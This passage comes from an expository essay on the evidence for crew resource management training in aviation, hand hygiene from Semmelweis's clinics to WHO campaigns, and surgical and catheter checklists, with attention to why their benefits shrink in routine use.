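Crew resource management changed considerably between 1981, when United introduced it, and 1998, when it became compulsory. Helmreich and colleagues divide the changes into five overlapping generations.

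| Period | What airlines taught | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| From 1981 | Leadership style, psychological testing, and games such as choosing supplies when lost on the Moon | Some pilots called it "charm school" |
| Mid-1980s | Team building, briefings, stress, and breaking a chain of errors | Pilots still complained of "psycho-babble" |
| Early 1990s | Use of automation; courses extended to cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics | The focus on reducing errors may have weakened |
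| From 1990 | CRM built into flying lessons, simulator tests and checklists | Pilots may carry out a procedure without knowing its purpose |
| Late 1990s | Error management: avoid errors, catch them, limit the damage | Nobody had yet evaluated it in 1999 |

United's consultants had adapted its first course from a program for corporate managers. Portland Monthly (2013) quotes a participant who remembered that the course opened with *12 Angry Men*, the film in which one juror's questions save an innocent defendant. Pilots had some reason to be irritated, because these early courses told them to communicate better without defining good cockpit behavior. Pilots accepted later courses more readily because those dealt with flying. In Rogers's terms, the trainers made the innovation more compatible with what pilots already valued.

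Pilots who accepted the training did not always keep to it. Helmreich and colleagues surveyed pilots several years after their first course and found that support for its basic ideas had declined, even where the airline gave refresher courses. They suspected weak backing from managers and examiners, or courses broadened to suit too many kinds of employee, but they had not tested either explanation. When they asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was that it helped people work together better. Few mentioned its original purpose of stopping errors from causing accidents.

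### The evidence that it works

Robert Helmreich, a psychologist at the University of Texas, worked with NASA from 1985 to evaluate crew resource management courses. His group used a 25-question survey of pilots' attitudes to command, communication and stress. In one test, the group used the answers to correctly classify more than 90 percent of pilots whom examiners had separately rated as effective or ineffective, so the survey seems to measure something that affects flying. In *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?* (1990), Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues reported that attitudes on all three subjects improved after training.

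A minority's attitudes got worse after the training, which the researchers called a boomerang effect. Among 1,371 people at one airline, attitudes to communication worsened for about 3 percent and attitudes to the effects of stress for 15 percent. Among 882 people in the Air Force's transport command, the figures were 11 and 17 percent. Some of this may be random variation between two answers to the same questionnaire. But the people whose scores fell also rated the course as less useful and said they were less likely to change their behavior. They may be the pilots who most needed the course, and Helmreich and colleagues later found that remedial training did little for them.

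Crews who coordinate well in a simulator while an examiner grades them may not do so on an ordinary flight. Stronger evidence comes from observers who watch normal flights without any consequences for the crew. They found that the training changed behavior where airlines backed it with simulator practice and refreshers, but that a significant percentage of pilots ignored advice from the courses, such as having a colleague verify changes to the flight computer.

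The psychologist Eduardo Salas and his colleagues reviewed 58 published evaluations of crew resource management training in 2001 and another 28 in 2006. Trainees generally liked the courses. The first review found that they usually learned from the training and changed their behavior. The second, which included work outside aviation, found mixed results for learning and behavior. Neither review could establish whether the training made flying safer.

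Accidents are too rare for accident rates to show whether the training works. The FAA counted 17 accidents among large airlines from 1984 to 1993 in which poor crew coordination was a probable cause. If training halved that rate, detecting the difference by the statistical standard used in the earlier example of five firms would have taken about 25 years without training and 25 years with it. Nothing else affecting safety could have changed during that time.

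The FAA compared accident rates before and after the 1998 training deadline. The rate of accidents of the kind CRM addresses fell by about 12 percent, and the rate of fatal ones fell by 25 percent, but neither fall was statistically significant. Many pilots had taken the training before 1998, which would hide part of any real benefit, while better terrain warnings arrived after the deadline and would exaggerate the benefit.

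By the FAA's estimates, the 1995 rule looks like a poor investment for large airlines. Training their crews would cost about $230 million over ten years. Preventing every accident caused by poor coordination would be worth $305 million, so the training had to prevent more than 75 percent of them to pay for itself. In 2011 the FAA assumed that training could prevent at most 25 percent of the fatal ones. By then it also placed a higher value on each life saved, but not high enough for the benefits to cover the cost.

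### Why airlines did not wait for proof

Large airlines had reasons to act even without evidence from a trial. The problem was unusually easy to observe, because investigators could listen to the cockpit recording after a crash and hear a junior officer fail to press his point. Pilots die in the accidents they cause, and the airline loses an aircraft and damages its reputation, so they bear most of the harm themselves. Airlines already trained their pilots regularly and could add a few hours to that training. The voluntary program of 1990 also gave them something they wanted in return.

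Large airlines also had accidents often enough to learn from their own. GAO's *Human Factors* (1997), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, identified about 15 accidents at the ten largest airlines from 1983 to 1995 in which pilots had not applied CRM properly, or roughly one per airline every nine years. The FAA counted 24 such accidents in about eleven years among some 1,600 charter and air taxi companies, or roughly one per company every 750 years. The two counts use different definitions, but not different enough to explain the gap.

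The FAA estimated that all 26 charter companies with more than 100 crew members taught CRM before it was required, along with about 40 of the 400 medium-sized ones and none of the 1,199 smallest. Cost can't have been the main obstacle, because a small company could develop a course for about $680 and teach it in three hours. In 2011, only 4 percent of companies had adopted the training, but they employed about 53 percent of the crew members.

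CRM was also easy to adopt because airlines could decide what the training included. In 1979 the NTSB asked the FAA to give inspectors criteria for judging crew communication training, and accepted a bulletin as a sufficient answer. Eighteen years later, the GAO found that inspectors still had no standard for CRM courses outside the voluntary program. One inspector had approved a course because he believed the airline "would probably establish a good program." The FAA replied that nobody had yet developed valid measures of CRM performance.

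Even in the voluntary program, which had a detailed method, training lagged behind enrollment. By September 1997, eight of the ten largest airlines had joined, but five of them had not yet trained any pilots under it. Delta had trained 60 percent of its pilots and United 50 percent.

The comparison with better-proven measures therefore makes CRM look somewhat better than it should. CRM reached first regular use quickly, and most large airlines followed within two decades, but an airline could meet the requirement with a much weaker version than the one researchers had evaluated. By contrast, a collision warning unit had to pass a technical test before an airline could install it.

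### Other countries and hospitals

Helmreich and colleagues report that CRM courses often had less impact at airlines that bought them from others, even within the United States, and that American courses did much worse abroad. They explain this with Geert Hofstede's measures of national culture. Where people defer strongly to authority, as Hofstede found in China and much of Latin America, a junior officer may think it disrespectful to question the captain. But the same countries often value group effort, which should make teamwork easier to teach. Pilots in Greece or Korea may follow CRM readily if the airline makes it a written rule. American pilots, who rank as individualists with little attachment to rules, had trouble with both teamwork and checklists.

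The explanation is plausible, though it can account for almost any result after the fact, and a national average is a poor guide to one airline's cockpits. Still, it led Malaysia's national airline and others to begin writing courses around their own cultures.

Medicine took up crew resource management about twenty years after aviation. According to Portland Monthly, hospital staff across the United States began similar training after a highly critical 1999 report on medical errors. Surgeons do not share their patients' risk as pilots share their passengers', but operating rooms have a hierarchy comparable to a cockpit's, and Helmreich and colleagues found that doctors, like pilots, tend to believe that stress does not affect their judgment.

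Deaths and injuries are common enough in hospitals for researchers to measure the effect of team training, which they could not do in aviation. Peter Nielsen and colleagues reported in 2007 on a trial that randomly assigned 15 hospitals' maternity units to team training or no training. The trained units started emergency cesareans faster, but harm to mothers and babies was no lower. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues reported better results from 108 American veterans' hospitals. Surgical death rates fell by 18 percent at the 74 that had trained their staff and by 7 percent at the 34 that had not. This study was not randomized, and the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate, so they had more room to improve. The program also included checklist-guided briefings, so the study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the checklist.

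## Hand hygiene in hospitals from the 1840s to today

Hospital staff carry infections from one patient to the next on their hands, and cleaning their hands between patients prevents many of these infections. Doctors have had good evidence for this since the 1840s and now widely accept it. Yet in most studies, staff clean their hands only about half the times they should.

### Semmelweis's two clinics

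In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second, and the day a woman arrived determined which clinic admitted her. Many women died of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, far more of them in the first clinic.

Ignaz Semmelweis became assistant physician there in July 1846. He had women give birth on their sides, as in the second clinic, and asked the priest who visited the dying to stop ringing his bell, but neither change helped. In March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student cut him with a scalpel during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the bodies of the mothers who had died. Students and doctors in the first clinic often went from autopsies to women in labor, whereas the midwives did no autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors carried "cadaverous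 particles" on their hands, and in mid-May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

| Year | Deaths in the first clinic | Deaths in the second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 459 of 4,010 women (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1847 (washing from mid-May) | 176 of 3,490 (5.0%) | 32 of 3,306 (1.0%) |
| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

In *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) recalculated the death rates by month from Semmelweis's own records. They found that the first clinic's rate fell from 11.3 percent between July 1840 and October 1846 to 2.0 percent between June 1847 and February 1849, or about one life saved for every eleven women admitted. The true gain was probably larger, because in the worst months before 1847 the clinic had moved sick women to other wards, where their deaths were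 not included in its death rate.

Before Semmelweis, Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen (1795) and Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston (1843) suspected birth attendants of spreading puerperal fever. According to an 1855 review, *Puerperal Fever, as a Private Pestilence*, few doctors read Holmes's essay because it appeared in a journal that closed after one year. Holmes reprinted the essay in 1855 to answer the obstetrician Charles Meigs, who asked why a contagion would kill women who had just given birth and spare everyone else.

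### Why his colleagues rejected the theory

In the familiar story, Vienna's doctors dismissed Semmelweis, stopped washing and let the deaths return. Historians usually give three reasons for the doctors' hostility. He could not explain how the particles he blamed caused disease, since the germ theory of childbed fever was thirty years away. His theory also implied that doctors had been killing their patients (Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran, 2025, *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*). And he did not publish his own full account until 1861, in a repetitive book, and he insulted his opponents.

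Semmelweis's results were already in print when his book appeared, so its lateness matters less than it seems. In April 1849 Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg obstetrician who had visited the clinic, published its deaths for each year from 1840 to 1848, in an article translated in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020). American doctors could read *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever* (1852), which called the evidence overwhelming. An editorial in a Paris medical journal discussed Wieger's figures but argued that deaths might have fallen for some other reason, since epidemics of childbed fever came and went unpredictably. Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, made the same objection.

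It was reasonable to doubt that chlorine washing had caused the fall in deaths. In 1841 the first clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from under 1 percent to more than 22 percent. The rate had also fallen to 4.9 percent in the five months to March 1847, before anyone washed in chlorine. Semmelweis could explain that fall. Another assistant, who rarely did autopsies, had run the clinic in those months, and the death rate jumped to 18 percent in the first full month after Semmelweis came back. But the first published report, by his friend Ferdinand von Hebra in December 1847, compared the high death rates of April and May 1847 with those of the next six months. It left out January to March, when the rate had been between 1 and 4 percent.

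That report also covered an autumn outbreak. At first Semmelweis required washing only on entry to the ward. In October doctors examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb, and 11 of the 12 women they examined after her developed childbed fever. He then required washing before every examination. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) argues that publishing so early did his cause lasting harm, because critics judged the method on its worst months.

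Handwashing probably continued after Semmelweis lost his post in March 1849. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract*, counted deaths under his successor, Carl Braun, until the end of 1853. They found 66 more than Semmelweis's rate would have produced, while a return to the rate of 1846 would have produced about 2,200 more. Braun opposed Semmelweis's claim that decaying matter was the only cause of childbed fever, and listed it 28th among 30 possible causes. But he gave it almost a third of his discussion and said that he enforced the washing strictly.

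Lynøe and colleagues are more pessimistic. They believe that staff washed half-heartedly, and they point out that the death rate in the first clinic reached 9.1 percent in 1854, just after the period Jadraque and Carter studied. By 1858 the rate was back to about 2 percent, which fits a serious lapse in washing better than its abandonment. Lynøe and colleagues also report that many European clinicians adopted the washing even though they rejected the theory. Nobody seems to have counted them, but the practice evidently spread faster than the explanation, which the Academy of Medicine in Paris was still rejecting in 1858.

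### How often staff clean their hands now

Researchers measure hand hygiene by compliance, the share of required occasions on which staff clean their hands. Since 2009 the standard list of occasions has been the "Five Moments" of the World Health Organization (WHO): before touching a patient, before a clean procedure, after contact with body fluids, after touching a patient, and after touching the patient's surroundings.

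The most cited estimate is from *Systematic review of studies on compliance with hand hygiene guidelines* (2010), which covered 96 studies published before 2009 and found median compliance of 40 percent. Compliance was 30 to 40 percent in intensive care and 50 to 60 percent elsewhere. Nurses complied 48 percent of the time and physicians 32 percent. The reviewers considered most of the studies weak, and some relied on staff to report their own compliance.

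In the review, staff cleaned their hands 21 percent of the time before touching a patient and 47 percent of the time afterwards. Cleaning beforehand protects only the patient, while cleaning afterwards also protects the worker. Staff seem to clean less often when the harm would fall only on someone else, although the gap may also arise because hands feel dirtier after contact.

Recent estimates of hand hygiene compliance are only slightly higher. Gibas, Kinsella and colleagues (2024), in *Staff Perspectives on Barriers & Facilitators to Meeting Hand Hygiene Goals*, cite a US national figure of about 50 percent. *Combating Healthcare-Associated Infections in Modern Hospitals*, a recent review, reports that many studies still find compliance below half. Duwal, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in a study at a Kathmandu hospital, describe compliance among health workers as very low.

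### What observers miss

Most of these rates come from observers on the ward. Staff clean their hands more often when they know someone is watching, an example of the Hawthorne effect. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* summarizes studies that measured the effect by comparing open with covert observation. The difference was 7 to 16 percentage points in studies before 2009 and 30 to 34 in studies using the Five Moments. One team recorded 21 uses of electronic dispensers an hour when staff were under observation and 8 when they were not.

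*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a four-year study in a São Paulo intensive care unit, helps separate the effect of being watched from differences between measurement methods. When a human observer and infrared sensors recorded the same period, they measured similar compliance, 65 and 71 percent. With no observer present, the sensors recorded 40 percent across 26,421 occasions. The sensors covered only two rooms, and because they ran day and night, the lower figure may partly reflect night shifts rather than the absence of an observer.

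The size of this bias makes trends hard to interpret. If staff now perform better for observers than they used to, a hospital can report a rise in compliance of 15 or 20 points with little change in what staff do when nobody is watching. Electronic systems avoid much of this problem, but a sensor at the door or on a dispenser can't easily tell whether a nurse cleaned her hands just before inserting a catheter. This is why many still regard direct observation as the gold standard, as an expert task force reports in *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*.

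### Why staff skip a step they agree with

The most obvious reason for low compliance is how often staff need to clean their hands. If a nurse in intensive care needs to do so 20 times an hour, and walking to a sink, washing and drying takes a minute, full compliance would take a third of her working time. Alcohol rub from a bedside dispenser takes about 20 seconds, which cuts the total to about seven minutes an hour. That is still a lot on a busy shift, and staff on the busiest wards need to clean their hands most often.

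Frequent washing also damages the skin, and Lister's surgeons had a similar complaint about carbolic acid. In *Improving compliance with hand hygiene in hospitals* (2000), the Geneva physician Didier Pittet concluded that staff can't be expected to comply without skin lotion and quick access to cleaning supplies.

The benefit of a single hand cleaning is too small for hospital staff to notice. An obstetric hospital in Vietnam raised hand hygiene compliance from 21.5 percent in 2010 to 75.1 percent in 2018, and infections fell from 1.10 to 0.45 per 1,000 patient-days. If staff needed to clean their hands 20 times a day for each patient, and better compliance caused the whole fall, they cleaned their hands roughly 16,000 extra times for each infection they prevented. Semmelweis, by contrast, could see his results within months because so many of his patients had been dying.

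When an infection occurs, the patient falls ill, usually days later, and nobody can say whose hands carried it. Still, the WHO estimates that 7 of every 100 patients in acute-care hospitals in rich countries, and 15 of every 100 in poorer countries, catch at least one infection there, and that about a tenth of those infected die.

Lack of knowledge does little to explain why hospital staff often fail to clean their hands. *Interventions to improve hand hygiene compliance in patient care* (2009), a Cochrane review of medical evidence, concluded that short, one-off teaching sessions were unlikely to improve compliance, even briefly.

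### Programs that raised compliance

The program that changed practice most began in a Geneva teaching hospital in the mid-1990s. The hospital put alcohol rub at the bedside, ran a hospital-wide campaign for its use, and had observers survey compliance twice a year (Pittet, Hugonnet and colleagues, 2000, *Effectiveness of a hospital-wide programme to improve compliance with hand hygiene*). The table compares its results with those of two later campaigns, as cited in *Hand hygiene after the COVID-19 pandemic*.

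| Program | Compliance | Infections acquired in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1994–1997 | 48% to 66% | 16.9% to 9.9% of patients |
| China, over four years | 69% to 92% | 1.10% to 0.91% |
| Vietnam, obstetric hospital, 2010–2018 | 22% to 75% | 1.10 to 0.45 per 1,000 patient-days |

None of these figures comes with a comparison hospital, so other changes may have lowered infections too. Infections fell by about 41 percent in Geneva and 17 percent in China, even though compliance rose slightly more in China. Different ways of counting infections could explain some of the difference.

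The hospital's use of alcohol rub, a measure that does not depend on observers, supports the Geneva result. It rose from 3.5 to 15.4 liters per 1,000 patient-days between 1993 and 1998. Washing with soap and water stayed the same, so nearly all the gain in compliance came from the rub. But the 1998 amount is enough for only about five 3-milliliter rubs per patient per day, which seems low for a hospital with 66 percent compliance, even allowing for soap. Walling notes in *Tips from Other Journals* that the gain was also largely confined to nurses.

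Pittet's review found that some earlier programs had raised compliance, but none had done so permanently. *A statewide approach to systematising hand hygiene behaviour in hospitals*, an Australian report, adds that compliance in most of them had never exceeded 61 percent. Before the campaign it describes, local efforts had relied on education and posters instead of measuring compliance and telling staff the results.

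In 2005 the WHO launched a worldwide campaign whose strategy combines alcohol rub where staff treat patients, training, observation with feedback, reminders on the ward, and visible support from the institution. Hospitals that adopt the package usually report higher compliance, but most evaluations are not randomized, and many are short. *Impact of WHO multimodal strategy on hand hygiene in a Tunisian hospital* (Hannachi, Ben Fradj and colleagues, 2026), for example, measured compliance for four weeks before a three-month program and for four weeks after it. This design can show whether staff respond, but not whether the change lasts the year. When staff can see the observers, the scores they receive as feedback also reflect how they behave while being watched.

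The Covid-19 pandemic gave staff a strong personal reason to clean their hands, but *Combating Healthcare-Associated Infections in Modern Hospitals* reports that it changed compliance only temporarily and caused shortages of hand sanitizer. The review also describes data from 27 Italian hospitals between 2017 and 2021, in which higher use of alcohol rub was associated with fewer infections and fewer resistant bacteria.

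### Repeated acts and one-time installation

Cleaning hands protects a patient only until the next contact, so staff have to repeat the same small effort each time, whereas a terrain warning system protects every flight after an airline installs it, provided the crew responds. Suppose staff touch a patient ten times in a day and each cleaning is independent. At 40 percent compliance, the chance that all ten contacts follow a cleaning is about 1 in 10,000. At 66 percent it is under 2 percent, and even at 90 percent it is about 35 percent. Partial compliance still helps, since each cleaning removes some risk, but reliable protection requires staff to clean their hands before nearly every contact.

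Deaths rose in September 1847, within four months of Semmelweis introducing handwashing. He blamed students and junior doctors, who he said were not washing carefully even though he was on the ward and the death rate had just fallen sharply.

Changing the setting worked better than asking for more effort. The Geneva hospital moved the cleaning agent to the bedside, so cleaning hands took less time but was still necessary. A more thorough change removes the reason for cleaning them. Before 1823, Vienna's students learned anatomy without dissecting corpses, and about 1 percent of mothers died. Even without chlorine washing, the midwives' clinic had a far lower death rate than the doctors' clinic, because midwives did not attend autopsies. Braun thought nobody could trust washing blindly, so he also wanted to bar students from examining women on any day they had touched a corpse. A supervisor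 could enforce that rule by checking a list of names once a day instead of watching everyone wash.

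## Medical checklists in trials and in routine use

Unlike hand cleaning, which is a single step that staff repeat all day, a medical checklist groups several steps in one procedure and requires someone to confirm that the team has done them. Two checklists, one for catheters and one for surgery, seemed to prevent so much harm in their first large studies that hospitals adopted them within a few years. Researchers who later studied them in ordinary hospitals found much smaller benefits, or improvements that were happening anyway.

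### The Michigan catheter program

A central venous catheter is a tube that doctors thread through a large vein until it ends at or near the heart. Intensive care units (ICUs) use it to give drugs and monitor patients, but bacteria can enter the blood along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports an estimated 80,000 such infections and up to 28,000 deaths from them a year in American ICUs.

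Their program in Michigan asked staff to follow five practices that the CDC already recommended. Staff were to wash their hands, use full sterile coverings while inserting the catheter, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin if possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed.

The checklist was a small part of the program. Each ICU named a doctor and a nurse as team leaders, who joined a conference call every other week and met other units' leaders twice a year. Staff put all the supplies on one cart. They could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Teams saw their own infection counts every month. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* reports that each team also included a senior manager.

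The 103 ICUs that reported data held 85 percent of the state's ICU beds. Within three months of starting the program, the median ICU's infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient has a catheter in place) to zero. The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, a reduction of 66 percent in a model that allowed for differences between hospitals.

The median could be zero without infections having been eliminated, because the units were small. The typical unit had about 500 catheter-days in three months. At a rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, the expected number of infections is 0.7, and about half of such units would record none by chance.

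The design's main weakness is its before-and-after comparison, which cannot separate the program's effect from that of anything else that changed in those months. Pronovost and colleagues could not randomize because every team wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no baseline data, mostly because they started immediately. The 53 units with complete data improved at least as much as the rest, which is reassuring. But nobody watched staff insert the catheters, so the researchers did not know how often staff followed the five practices or which practices mattered.

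### The surgical checklist

The WHO launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in June 2008. The idea came from aviation, according to *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a 2025 review. The checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three pauses.

| Pause | What the team confirms |
|---|---|
| Before anesthesia | The patient's identity, procedure and consent; a mark on the site; a working oxygen monitor; allergies; airway problems; preparation for heavy blood loss |
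| Before the first cut | Everyone's name and role; the patient, site and procedure again; what might go wrong; antibiotics within the past hour; X-rays or scans on display |
| Before the patient leaves | The procedure performed; counts of needles and sponges; labels on specimens; faulty equipment; concerns about recovery |

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, four in rich countries and four in poorer ones. The researchers followed 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist over one week to one month, and then followed 3,955 more. The in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

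The results varied greatly between hospitals. At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and the wound infection rate fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. At the other hospitals combined, the complication rate fell from about 10 to 7 percent.

The improvement at one of the richer hospitals is harder to explain. Its complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent, although it was already carrying out all six measured safety steps for 94 percent of its patients and that figure did not change. The introductions and briefings may have helped, since the hospital had not held formal briefings before, but the researchers could not measure how well teams did them. Otherwise, the cause was chance or something unrelated to the checklist.

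Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to leave little time for unrelated improvement. They also found the same result whether or not a data collector was in the operating room. But staff knew their hospital was in a study, and the researchers conceded they could not rule out a Hawthorne effect.

### Ontario's hospitals

Governments acted before a second study was published. The United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up nationwide programs when the first appeared, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

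*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied 101 hospitals, which covered nearly all surgery in the province. All had introduced a checklist between June 2008 and September 2010, 37 of them in April 2010 alone. The study compared operations in the three months before each hospital introduced its checklist with those in the three months after, more than 200,000 operations in all. The risk of death fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. A separate analysis of children's surgery in Ontario also found no improvement.

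Ontario's data rule out anything like the halving of deaths in the WHO study, but a modest benefit remains possible. The margin of error runs from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. If the measured difference were real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths every three months. Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because 61 percent went home the same day and a fifth were having eye surgery. Among those who stayed in the hospital, deaths fell from 1.71 to 1.58 percent, which was also not statistically significant.

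Hospitals measured their own compliance, typically by having a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decide whether the team had completed the checklist. After June 2010 the reported rate for the province never fell below 98 percent. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial published with the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

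Figures from a Dutch hospital give some reason to share his doubts. Urbach and colleagues cite a study there in which teams fully completed the checklist in only 39 percent of operations after it became mandatory. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77 percent lower for patients whose teams completed it, and 57 percent higher for patients whose teams did not use it at all. Skipping the checklist should not make surgery more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed, so the higher odds probably mean that teams skipped it when patients were in immediate danger. The same bias would also exaggerate the benefit of completing it.

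### The English version of Michigan

Matching Michigan, a program that ran in England from April 2009 to March 2011, aimed to reduce catheter infections to Michigan's rate of 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days. It used the Michigan team's materials, and 215 of England's 223 ICUs sent in data. Units joined in four groups at different times, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison.

Over 20 months the infection rate in adult units fell by 60 percent, from 3.7 to 1.48, but the program may not have caused the decline. Each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after its training, and the decline did not speed up after a group was trained. Infections that patients had caught before entering intensive care fell just as fast, although the program did not address them. A before-and-after study without these comparisons would have counted the program as a success.

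*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes two common disappointments in efforts to improve care. A program may bring no more improvement than was already under way, or it may work the first time but less well when others repeat it, a pattern they call the decline effect.

The English program may have failed to beat the trend partly because hospitals were adopting the same five practices by other routes, so its result does not show that the practices are useless. Many English hospitals had already introduced chlorhexidine, sterile drapes were becoming easier to get, and alcohol rub was everywhere. Units waiting to join could also read about the methods on a public website and may have started early.

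The infection rates are also less reliable than they look, because doctors find a bloodstream infection only if they order a blood culture. In 17 English units that reviewers checked, the number of cultures ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days. Staff who trust the new precautions may suspect the catheter less often and order fewer tests, which would lower the recorded rate without anyone intending it. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that the variation prompted a standardized national surveillance system.

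### Later studies

Studies with comparison groups suggest that the Michigan program had some effect of its own. According to *Explaining Matching Michigan*, deaths in the hospital fell more at 95 Michigan hospitals than at 364 others in the region, but deaths within 30 days did not. In a trial outside Michigan that randomly assigned groups of patients or staff rather than individuals, hospitals using the program improved faster than the general trend.

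The surgical checklist also has some randomized evidence. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues noted that no randomized trial had shown it to work. The next year, Arvid Haugen and colleagues published a trial from two Norwegian hospitals in which five surgical specialties began using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

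The case for the checklist may be strongest in poorer countries. In the WHO study, deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.0 percent at the four poorer hospitals and from 0.9 to 0.6 percent at the richer ones, where the change was not statistically significant. *Transforming surgical care and safety*, a narrative review from 2025, recommends the checklist for poorer countries on the grounds that it makes care more consistent where staff and supplies are short. But teams there don't always use it. A 2026 audit of a neurosurgical center in Nepal, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that staff had not filled in the form for 38 percent of emergency operations. Across all emergency operations, teams paused before the first cut in 67 percent, confirmed the patient's identity in 53 percent and marked the surgical site in 20 percent.

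### Why routine use achieved less

The most popular explanation for Ontario's results is that surgical teams did not carry out the checklist fully. As a rough calculation, suppose that the checklist cuts complications by 36 percent and deaths by 47 percent, as in the WHO study, that Ontario's teams completed it in 39 percent of operations, as Dutch teams did, and that a partly completed checklist does nothing. Complications should then have fallen by 14 percent and deaths by 18 percent. That fall in deaths is just within Ontario's margin of error, but the largest fall in complications within the margin is about 10 percent. So either fewer than 30 percent of operations had a fully completed checklist, or the hospitals' administrative records missed part of the improvement, or the WHO study overestimated the effect.

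The original effect was probably overstated, because hospitals whose results improve are more likely to publish them. Of 101 hospitals in Ontario, six had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes. Any of the six could have published an impressive before-and-after study. The Norwegian trial is evidence against overstatement, but it included only two hospitals, too few to show what would happen across a hundred.

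Others point to missing leadership and feedback. Ontario did not require team training, and Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the WHO study, the studies with large effects combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer one. A lack of training can't be the whole explanation either, because 97 of the 101 hospitals used a special program or teaching to introduce the checklist. In England, units that attended both training days had no lower infection rates than the others. Feedback seems to change what staff do. *Overview of medical errors and adverse events*, a 2012 review, describes a cluster-randomized trial in which feedback meetings, expert teaching and written protocols improved the steps that prevent catheter infections.

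A trial could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning hospitals to receive the form alone, team training and feedback alone, or both.

| Explanation | Form alone | Training and feedback alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams do not carry out the checklist properly without support | Little change | Little change | Clear fall in complications |
| Training and feedback produced the benefit | Little change | Clear fall | Clear fall |
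| The original effect was overstated | Little change | Little change | Little change, even where teams complete every item |

The trial would also need recordings, or observers whom staff do not recognize, to show what teams do. Comparing the resulting counts with the hospitals' own reports would show how far hospitals overstate compliance. The analysis should compare hospitals rather than patients, because of the bias in the Dutch figures. Rapid adoption has made such a trial harder to run, since few hospitals are left that have never used the form.

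### How the form spreads without the benefit

Ontario's hospitals all adopted a checklist within 20 months of the WHO study's publication, far faster than airlines adopted crew training. The form costs almost nothing, and a ministry can count completed forms from its offices but can't see whether a surgeon listened when a nurse raised a concern. Hospitals therefore had much more reason to fill in the form than to change how their teams behaved.

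The first hospitals also received support that was more expensive and less visible than the checklist itself. In the WHO study, each hospital had a local leader, the backing of its managers, a full-time data collector and a visit from the lead researchers. The Michigan teams had calls every two weeks and received results every month. A hospital that copied only the checklist could truthfully report that it had adopted the same measure.

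Fidelity can also vary between parts of the same program. *Impact of two bundles on central catheter-related bloodstream infection* (Padilla Fortunatti, 2017) measured it in an ICU in Chile. Staff complied with 94.7 percent of the steps for inserting a catheter but only 62.9 percent of the steps for looking after it later. Supervisors watched about half of the insertion work. Infections still fell by more than half compared with an earlier control group. Staff insert a catheter once, with the equipment at hand, but have to look after it every day.

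Some of the benefit may last even where teams neglect the checklist, because certain steps need a decision only once. Before the Michigan program began, 19 percent of its hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 64 percent had it on their catheter carts. If chlorhexidine is the only antiseptic on the cart, a doctor will use it whether or not anyone reads out the checklist.

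## The gap between medical research and practice

Ontario's hospitals adopted a surgical checklist within 20 months of the study behind it, far sooner than the 17 years that medical research is said to take to reach practice. The 17-year figure comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000). *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an influential American report on the quality of care, cited that paper and gave the lag as "about 15 to 20 years". *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) found that 77 of 135 recent articles citing Balas and Boren repeated the 17-year figure.

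### How Balas and Boren built the figure

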